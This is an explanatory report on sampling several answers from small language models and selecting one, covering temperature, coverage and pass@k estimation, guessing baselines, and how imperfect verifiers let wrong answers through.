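# Sampling several answers from a small language model and keeping one: when it improves reliability and when it hides failures

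## What does it mean to sample several answers and keep one?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction (the prompt), it produces an answer piece by piece, usually picking the pieces partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different answer each time. In resampling, a developer runs the model several times on one prompt and uses a rule to choose the answer that the user sees. Each complete answer is an attempt, and the rule, which may be a vote, a score or a test, is the selector. Resampling needs no retraining, and it appeals most to people who run small models, since a small model's single answer is often wrong. How much it helps depends largely on whether the model gets a prompt wrong only occasionally or gives the same wrong answer every time.

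### How one prompt leads to different answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take four or five. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit marks a likelier continuation. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, write it as

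pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the developer sets. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes fresh logits for the next token. This goes on until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and that only three tokens are in play, with logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The formula gives these probabilities:

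| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it out. In the limit of zero temperature, called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. It would answer Canberra every time, and repeated runs would match apart from small numerical differences between machines. Getting different answers therefore requires sampling at a temperature above zero. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, e.g., by keeping only the 40 most probable.

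One unlucky draw can spoil a whole answer, because every later token builds on it. Once the text says "Sydney", the most likely continuation is a paragraph about Sydney. As a rough illustration, if each token in a 200-token answer had a 0.5% chance of an error that the model never recovers from, only about 37% of attempts (0.995 to the power of 200) would avoid such an error. Real models sometimes recover, so the figure overstates the damage, but it shows how a model that gets nearly every token right can still give unreliable answers.

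*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the technical paper on the early language model GPT-2, shows how much samples from the same prompt can differ. It prints six unselected continuations of one blog post about a mint chocolate cake. All six begin with the word "recipe", but one continues with plausible baking instructions, including an oven temperature and a time, while another moves from rules about cookie crumbs to a card with kittens on it.

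Answers from current small models also vary a good deal, at least on problems that are hard for them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, drew five attempts per maths problem at a temperature of 0.7. On average, the five attempts gave 3.8 different final answers for a Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 3.0 for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion. Each problem has only one correct answer, so most of these different answers were wrong.

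The average sampled attempt is often worse than the greedy answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured this on models from 2024. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and 72.0% on average over 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. The half-billion-parameter model of the same family fell from 31.7% to 14.3%. The size of the loss depends on the model, and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat lost only 1.4 points on the same problems. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparatively simple open-ended requests, sampling did slightly better than greedy decoding for most models. Where sampling lowers accuracy, a selector must make up that loss before it improves on greedy decoding.

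### Small models and what they get wrong

A model's size is the number of parameters it has, which are the values adjusted during training. In this report, a small language model has up to about 10 billion parameters and can run on one consumer device or a cheap server. This boundary is a convention. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, sets it much higher in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and puts models with 4 billion parameters or fewer in a separate "tiny" class. Yang and colleagues count any model with 7 billion or more as large.

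Much of the interest in small models comes from how little memory they need. Four billion parameters at 16 bits each fill 8 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Rounded to 4 bits each, they fill 2 gigabytes, which suits a phone. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this rounding cut the Qwen model's greedy score on GSM8K from 39% to 20.5%. They say that memory, battery life, delay on cloud servers and privacy push developers towards small models. A model that runs on the user's own machine can answer without sending the text anywhere. They ran their own experiments, with thousands of attempts, on a single MacBook Pro.

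Small models are weakest at factual knowledge. The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so a model that declines whenever it lacks the answer has a rate of zero. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80% for Qwen3.5 4B, an open model from Alibaba. Per hundred questions, the model answered about 13 correctly and 70 wrongly, and declined 17. The 9-billion-parameter version had a nearly identical overall score.

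The strongest models are far ahead. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test of October 2026, the best accuracy is 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) and the lowest hallucination rate is 4% (Gemini 4 Argon). The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the March and October figures are not directly comparable. If anything, the change makes the gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. A moderate increase in size does not close the gap. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters matched versions of GPT-5 on general ability but scored -42 and -45 on the benchmark's index, against -10 for GPT-5. (The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.) It seems that a model needs fewer parameters to reason well than to store a large number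 of facts.

The March figures do not cover K2 Horizon 3.7B or MiniCPM5-2B, which now lead the general ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. The pattern in those figures still matters for resampling, because a model that guesses on four out of five of the questions it cannot answer will rarely decline on its own. The software around it therefore has to decide when to withhold an answer.

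### Four kinds of bad output

False facts are only part of the problem. For example, a shop might use a small model to answer customers and fill in its database.

A false fact is a wrong statement about the world. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, the model answers "Charlotte Brontë". (It was George Eliot.)

A model contradicts a supplied source when it misstates something in a text included in the prompt. For example, the prompt says a warranty runs for 24 months, and the model tells the customer it runs for 12. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, describes models that contradict their source even when the prompt contains the relevant passage. The word "hallucination" covers these contradictions, false facts, and claims that the source does not support.

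Output is malformed when it breaks a format that another program relies on. For example, a database may require a name and a date in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, but the model leaves out the date or the closing bracket.

An answer can be true and well formed but still fail the user because it is too long or off topic. For example, a customer who wants one sentence about returns might get six paragraphs that end with advice on shoe care.

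A selector can only filter out failures it can detect, and some of these are easier to detect than others. A few lines of code can find a missing bracket or count the words. Finding the wrong warranty period requires comparing the answer with the source, and finding the wrong novelist requires knowledge that the small model may not have.

### Generate, select, then return or abstain

Nearly every version of the method follows the same three steps. The system generates N attempts, either all at once or one after another until one passes a check. It then applies the selector. Finally, it returns the chosen attempt or abstains, meaning it returns no answer or passes the question to a person or a larger model.

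There are a few kinds of selector. A majority vote returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N returns the attempt that a scoring model or a judge model scores highest. A verifier, such as a format validator or a unit test, accepts or rejects each attempt on its own. Attempts can also be scored by the probability the generating model assigned to them, which takes very little extra computation. For free text, where no two attempts match word for word, some systems replace the vote by returning the attempt most similar to all the others.

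None of these methods can return a correct answer that is not among the attempts, so their accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one attempt is correct. When every attempt is wrong, a verifier can reject the whole batch, but voting and best-of-N scoring still return an answer unless the developer sets a threshold for abstaining, such as a minimum share of the votes.

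Computation grows with the number of answers sampled. Yang and colleagues count one greedy answer as one generation pass and a vote over five attempts as five. On a phone, the vote takes roughly five times the computation for one reply, which reduces the savings that made the small model attractive.

### Early uses

Choosing from a list of candidates is much older than chatbots. Speech recognisers and translation programs long used a fast model to propose a list of possible sentences and a slower, better one to reorder the list and keep the top entry. Some of those techniques are still in use. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) lists minimum Bayes risk decoding, the similarity rule described above, among today's common selectors and cites Kumar and Byrne (2002) for it.

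With GPT-2, a human reader chose which sample to keep. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which was large for its time but is small now. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it took "a few tries to get a good sample", and that about half of the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI labelled each of the eight texts it displayed with the number of tries. By those labels, three were first tries, including a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. A short report of a celebrity shoplifting took two tries, an essay on the American Civil War took five, and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25.

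The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries. Its second sentence calls the unicorns "four-horned". Whoever picked it was presumably looking for fluent, coherent prose, and the sample has that despite the mistake. Labeling the samples with the number of tries was still good practice, because it let readers estimate how the model behaved without selection.

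A year later Google built the choice into Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana and colleagues used a procedure they called sample-and-rank, which draws N replies at random and sends the one with the highest probability under the model. They set N to 20 and the temperature to 0.88. For comparison they tried beam search, which looks for the most probable reply by extending several partial sentences side by side. When the question was "Why do you like the ocean?", seven of beam search's ten candidates were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, marine biology and growing up in the desert.

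The model gave the dull replies much higher probabilities than the interesting ones. The ranking step therefore used a measure that gave its highest scores to bad replies, and it seems to have worked because 20 random draws rarely include such replies. Consistent with this, the replies made sense less often in a trial with 400 draws than with 20.

### Random slips and fixed errors

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The first has a 30% chance of failing on any question, and its attempts are independent. The second always fails on the same 30% of questions and never on the rest. Each model then makes five attempts per question, and a perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever there is one. The first model fails only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, so its score rises to 99.8%. The second model stays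 at 70% however many attempts it makes.

The first model makes random slips, which another attempt may avoid, while the second makes fixed errors, which every attempt repeats. If the wrong answers also mean the same thing each time, researchers call this a self-consistent error. A benchmark that records one answer per question does not distinguish the two models. For example, Qwen3.5 4B gave 70 wrong answers per hundred, but the published rates do not show how many of them would have changed on a second attempt.

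Farinhas and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of communication engineering, with the model as a sender that transmits one message several times over noisy lines. If the noise on each line is independent and a single attempt fails with probability ε, a perfect selector choosing among N attempts fails with probability ε^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. They add that independence may not be realistic when all the attempts come from the same model. Every attempt uses the same parameters and prompt, so a gap in the training data or an ambiguous instruction affects all of them.

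Most real prompts fall between these extremes, depending on the gap between the logits. If training had left Sydney's logit 8 points above Canberra's, a sampler at temperature 1 would name Canberra about three times in 10,000 attempts, so the error is fixed for any practical N. Raising the temperature to 2 lifts the chance to nearly 2%, but it also makes every other token in the answer more random. When Song and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1.5, the model struggled to solve maths and coding problems. Greedy decoding removes the distinction between fixed errors and errors that vary across samples, because every error repeats.

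The kind of mistake in an output is not enough to tell whether it is a slip or a fixed error. A missing bracket usually suggests a slip and a wrong capital a fixed error, but a model may also omit the same field on every attempt because the prompt describes it badly, or guess a different wrong date each time. Sampling several answers gives some evidence, because answers that vary suggest guessing. Agreement is harder to interpret. If ten attempts to name Australia's capital all give Sydney, a program that only compares the attempts with one another cannot distinguish them from ten that all give the correct answer, Canberra.

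## How often does at least one attempt succeed?

Coverage, the ceiling on what any selector can achieve, depends for one prompt only on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, and on the number of attempts, N. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, three attempts give 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The number of attempts required grows quickly as p falls. A 95% chance of at least one correct attempt takes 5 attempts at p = 0.5, 29 at p = 0.1, 299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. At p = 0 no number is enough. (The probability that all N attempts succeed is p^N, which shrinks as N grows.)

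The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is true for a fixed prompt and fixed settings because the program makes fresh random draws each time. A weakness that all the attempts share lowers p for that prompt.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows p for a real prompt, so researchers estimate coverage from a batch of attempts and usually report it as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts allowed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with defining the measure and deriving its standard estimator. A researcher draws n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and computes

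pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts are correct and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 56 of them include only wrong attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the coverage formula instead would give 67.2%. Unlike the first method, which is unbiased, this shortcut is too low on average because coverage rises more slowly as p increases. A count of correct attempts that is too low therefore lowers the estimate by more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it.

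Measured coverage can still miss rare successes. As *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out, with n attempts per problem, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, then 100 attempts have about a 90% chance of producing no correct answer. A measured coverage of zero therefore puts a rough upper limit on p but does not prove that the model can never succeed.

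### Why an average success rate misleads

A benchmark score is an average over many prompts, so putting it into the formula can overestimate coverage. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0. Ten attempts per prompt solve 99.4% of the first half and none of the rest, so coverage is about 50%, but the formula gives 89% for the average p of 0.2. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the average never underestimates coverage, and overestimates it whenever prompts differ in difficulty and k is above 1.

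The error can be large. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave small models 100 command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing code. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42.0% of single attempts. If every task had p = 0.42, 32 attempts would almost certainly solve all of them, but the measured coverage was 85.0%. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, while GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, succeeded 26 times.

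Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why coverage grows much more slowly across a whole benchmark than on one prompt. The chance of total failure falls exponentially on each prompt, but prompts with a tiny p stay unsolved for many attempts and eventually account for most of the average failure rate. If a benchmark's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% of prompts unsolved, and halving that remainder takes about twice as many attempts. If every prompt had p = 0.5 instead, each extra attempt would halve the remainder. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the slower decline, a power law, appears at large N only if the distribution of p near zero also follows a power law. They found such a distribution, with many very hard problems, when they tested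 the Pythia models, a family of small research models, on competition maths.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The data on Pythia came from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), the study that did most to draw attention to coverage. They drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem, at a temperature of 0.6 for most tasks. Their problems included 128 competition maths questions from MATH and 140 competitive programming problems, with test cases, from CodeContests. For SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix reported faults in real software, they made 250 attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has far more than 10 billion parameters.

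| Model | Task | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all sizes tested | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

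Gemma-2B's coverage rose more than 300-fold, but only to about ten of the 140 problems, or 7%. If its successes had been spread evenly over the problems, the formula would have predicted 86%. The Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, never solved a programming problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code. Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes, and a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to make the same gain.

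In the Llama result on MATH, coverage was much higher than usable accuracy. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct final answer to 126 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues then tried a majority vote and two selectors that used a scoring model. The best of the three methods answered 41.41% of the problems correctly, or about 53, barely above the 40.50% reached with 100 attempts. On more than 70 problems, at least one attempt was correct but the method chose a wrong answer.

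Suvarna and colleagues found the same two effects in models from 2026. On the easier task set, the coverage of Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for command-line work, rose from 55.1% with one attempt to 84.0% with 32, above GLM-5.2's 72.8% with one attempt. On the harder set, it rose from 31.5% to 61.8%, which was only level with GLM-5.2. When Qwen3.5-9B chose among its own 32 attempts on the easier set, it succeeded on 54.2% of tasks, although at least one attempt was correct on 85.0%.

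### Several small attempts or one large one

Thirty-two attempts by a small model may use more compute than one by a large model, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can make almost nine attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one, if their answers are equally long. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models of these two sizes. At every compute budget they tested, the 8B model had the higher coverage on GSM8K, on MATH and on MiniF2F, a set of maths problems that require a machine-checkable proof. On CodeContests, the 70B model almost always had the higher coverage for the same compute. One plausible reason is that many programming problems have a p near zero for the smaller model, so even nine attempts would rarely solve them.

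In one price comparison, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. These prices are long out of date. The comparison also relies on unit tests to identify a working fix, and a developer without such tests would get less from the five attempts.

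In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that counting arithmetic is a poor way to measure the resources that repeated sampling needs, because reading memory is often the bottleneck. To generate each token, a model reads back stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones. A busy server can read the model's parameters once for many attempts, but it must separately read the stored results for the text each attempt has generated. In small models, these results take up a lot of memory relative to the parameters. Qwen3-0.6B's parameters take up 1.2 gigabytes, and its stored results for 32,000 tokens take up another 3.5. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes to store results for the same number of tokens.

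When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted this memory traffic, the advantage of small models on hard contest maths mostly disappeared. Below about 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, moving to a larger model raised coverage more than using the same resources for extra attempts. In a family distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion. The extra memory traffic grows with the square of the answer's length, so it matters much more for long chains of reasoning than for a one-paragraph reply.

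Roberts and colleagues study a different question, how a developer should use a fixed training budget and a fixed sampling budget, and their answer is more favourable to small models. They conclude from 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters that the developer should train a smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and then sample it more often. Their compute formula counts two operations per parameter and leaves out the memory traffic that changed the result in *Kinetics*. Both studies measure coverage, so both assume a selector that never misses a correct attempt.

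If a larger model does not fit in a device's memory, extra attempts from a smaller model are the only way to use more computation on that device. In translation tests, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) found that larger models generally gave better quality for the same computation, but a 14B model choosing among eight candidates matched a single translation by a 72B model and needed about 28 gigabytes of memory instead of 114. Neither model would fit on a phone, but the same reasoning applies at smaller sizes.

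### How much of the gain is lucky guessing?

On maths benchmarks, an attempt usually counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, whatever the reasoning. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, object that a model with thousands of attempts may just guess the right number. They tested this with a baseline that ignores the question and submits the k most common answers in the MATH training set for every problem. In order of frequency, those answers begin 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10. Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on does nearly as well for up to about 100 guesses.

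On the same 128 problems that Brown and colleagues used, a thousand of these fixed guesses covered 73%. That is more than Pythia-160M reached with 10,000 attempts. To show what a model adds, Yona and colleagues rescale its coverage as

(model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

so that zero means no better than guessing. Every Pythia model came out below zero. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model, had 97% coverage at a thousand attempts, which rescales to 89%.

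They also tried a mixture of 10 real attempts followed by 990 guesses from the list. This covered 91% for the 70B model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it covered 87%, against 94% for a thousand real attempts. With a budget of 100 answers, both methods covered 83% for that model. Most of what the models could do beyond guessing therefore appeared in the first ten attempts. However, the guessing baseline has an advantage because it never repeats an answer, while a model often does. Matching totals also don't prove that the model's later successes were guesses.

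Reading the models' reasoning provides more direct evidence. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, a problem about two cyclists, the model multiplied 2 by an unexplained 5, wrote down the equation 10 = 4x, and concluded that x = 5, which was marked correct. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the easier GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%. So the objection is strongest for weak models on hard problems, which is also where the increases in coverage look largest.

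Repeated guessing can produce at least one correct answer on any task with a short list of likely answers. In multiple choice, the extreme case, random guessing among four options covers 94% of questions within ten attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason. Yona and colleagues found that guessing also overtook repeated sampling on factual questions with few possible answers, such as a footballer's position. Guessing is unlikely to produce a working program or a formal proof, so it is unlikely to explain Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests, although a wrong program can still pass weak test cases.

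To exclude guesses, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. In practice, a judge model has to assess the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the final answer agreed with the steps before it, and they did not reliably detect the planted errors. For a developer, comparing coverage with a list of common answers takes less computation and is easier to interpret.

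### Why near-identical attempts add little

The formula for coverage contains only p and N, so varied attempts don't raise coverage by themselves. Different wordings of the same wrong answer add nothing, and neither do many different wrong answers. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and another on its own shortest correct solutions. Over 32 attempts at each grade-school maths problem, the first copy gave 1.3 fewer distinct answers than at the start of training, and the second gave 0.6 more. Single-attempt accuracy was 63.4% for the first copy and 57.1% for the second, but at 32 attempts their coverage was nearly equal, at 96.9% and 97.2%.

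Variety among the attempts matters when the model could get the answer either right or wrong. When the attempts at a prompt are nearly identical, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is usually close to 0 or 1, so attempts after the first rarely change the outcome.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, tends to make a model's attempts more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages, drawing 16 attempts per prompt. The two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, though their wording stayed varied. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for the version trained to reason at length, while coverage at 16 attempts was between 94% and 97% for all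 the models. The base model usually had a correct answer somewhere among its 16 attempts, and post-training made nearly every attempt correct. This is better for the user, but it means that resampling adds little.

The narrowing sometimes lowers coverage too. On HumanEval, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved more problems than the instruction-tuned version on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer over 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this is general, and that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions the base model already had while losing some others. Results for small models are mixed. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), training lowered a 1.7B model's coverage at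 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3% or less. A 4B model's coverage rose from 63.3% to 64.2%, partly because the untrained version often ran past the length limit before finishing.

A developer cannot easily undo post-training, but can change the temperature. In the earlier example, where training had left Sydney's logit 8 points above Canberra's, 100 attempts have about a 3% chance of including Canberra at temperature 1 and an 84% chance at temperature 2. Raising the temperature also lowers p on prompts that the model usually gets right. According to *CarBoN* (2025), the best temperature therefore rises with both the number of attempts and the difficulty of the problem.

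Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, suggest spreading attempts over several temperatures. They drew 1,024 attempts at each of twelve temperatures from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Pooling all of these, plus one greedy answer, raised average coverage by 7.3 points over 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6, but the pooled method had about twelve times as many attempts. For the 4B model on the AIME 2025 maths contest, they also ran a fairer test with 13,312 attempts at a single temperature. The extra attempts produced more correct final answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and judged these to be guesses. Pooling temperatures added 6.7 points, which is two of the contest's 30 problems.

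Wu and colleagues saw little difference between temperatures when the model made only a few attempts, because the problems a model solves within a few attempts are ones it can solve at any temperature. The five or ten attempts a phone can reasonably run fall in that range.

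## What happens when the check that picks the answer makes mistakes?

Coverage counts a prompt as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. A working system needs a selector to find the correct attempt, and most selectors make mistakes. If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts, a system that samples more attempts returns more right answers but also more wrong ones.

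### A retry loop with a fallible check

In a retry loop, the program generates an attempt and runs a check on it. If the attempt passes, the program returns it. If not, the program tries again, and if all N allowed attempts fail, it returns no answer. On a given prompt, each attempt is correct with probability p. The check accepts a correct attempt with probability t, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-positive rate.

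So an attempt is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct, known as the precision, is

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

N does not appear in this formula. Each attempt is a new, independent sample, so on a given prompt an answer accepted on the tenth try is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of returning a correct answer as the precision multiplied by the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt. Only the second factor grows with N. The same holds if the program generates all N attempts at once and picks at random among those that pass.

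Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a check accepts 90% of its correct attempts and 20% of its wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 27% chance of being correct and accepted, a 14% chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 59% chance of being rejected. About 66% of accepted answers (27/41) are therefore correct.

| Maximum attempts | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
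| 1 | 59.0% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 52.3% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 65.5% | 34.0% |

Without any check, the model would give 30% right answers and 70% wrong ones, so the loop is a clear improvement. Its advantage over a single checked attempt is less clear. Going from one attempt to ten reduces "no answer" results by 58.5 percentage points, of which 38.5 become right answers and 20 become wrong ones. In that 20% of cases, the user receives a wrong answer that has passed the check instead of seeing that the system failed.

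If a model answers correctly with probability p, and a check accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones therefore improves the model's odds by a factor of 4.5. Accepted answers are then right 98% of the time on an easy prompt with p = 0.9, but only 19% of the time at p = 0.05. At p = 0, where the model repeats a fixed error or doesn't know the answer, every accepted answer is wrong. A single attempt then delivers a wrong answer with probability 20%, and sampling up to ten times until the check accepts an answer raises that probability to 89%.

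A low t does much less harm than a high f. If f is zero, as with a program that checks formal proofs, rejecting correct attempts only makes the loop run longer. A very small f is nearly as good for short loops. Iyengar proves that, over N attempts, a nonzero f lowers the share of right answers by at most N times f, compared with a check that has the same t and an f of zero. With f = 0.1% and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point.

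### Making the check stricter

Some checks produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold an attempt must reach to be accepted. A higher threshold rejects more wrong attempts but also more correct ones. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loop's accuracy on a prompt depends only on p and on the check's ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold changes.

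Suppose that raising the threshold in the earlier example reduces t from 0.9 to 0.1 and f from 0.2 to 0.01. Precision rises from 66% to 81%, but the average number of attempts needed to find an answer that passes rises from 2.4 to 27. Raising the threshold further improves precision only if f falls by a larger factor than t. If the ratio t/f settles at 10, precision stays at 81% however strict the check becomes. The limit on precision depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, where the check accepts almost nothing.

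Best-of-N has no threshold, but Dorner and colleagues show that as N grows, its accuracy converges to the same value the loop approaches as its threshold gets stricter. Under weak assumptions, the loop does better for the same average amount of computation, though it is harder to run in parallel.

They also prove that accuracy with a few attempts can't be used to predict accuracy with many. The threshold for accepting an answer gets stricter as the number of attempts grows, so accuracy comes to depend on a different part of the verifier's ROC curve. On one grade-school maths question, with Qwen3-1.7B generating the attempts, different verifiers gave similar accuracy when there were few attempts but diverged as the number grew. A developer who has tested five attempts therefore can't safely extrapolate to a hundred.

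A strict check can reduce the number of correct answers when retries aren't possible. Iyengar studied software repairs by an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is well above the small range. With one attempt per issue, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no other attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the error rates from a small labelled trial, chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This scoring treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, which would not suit many applications.

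### Weak models and incomplete tests

The most direct evidence on false positives comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the verifier. They judged whether programs were actually correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

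They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model, at a temperature of 0.8. The models included several small ones, such as Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as well as GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. They compared each model's accuracy on a single attempt with the accuracy of its programs that had passed the original tests. The second figure is the precision from the previous formula, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited retries.

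Weaker models had lower precision, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. One false positive came from CodeGen-6B, on a problem that asks for the positive numbers in a list. Its program also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which used only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. A Code Llama 7B program meant to sort number words silently dropped duplicates.

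These results imply that if a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's precision, the weak model can't catch up by retrying. For example, if the strong model solves 88% of problems on the first try and 80% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model can reach at most 80% accuracy, however many times it retries. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

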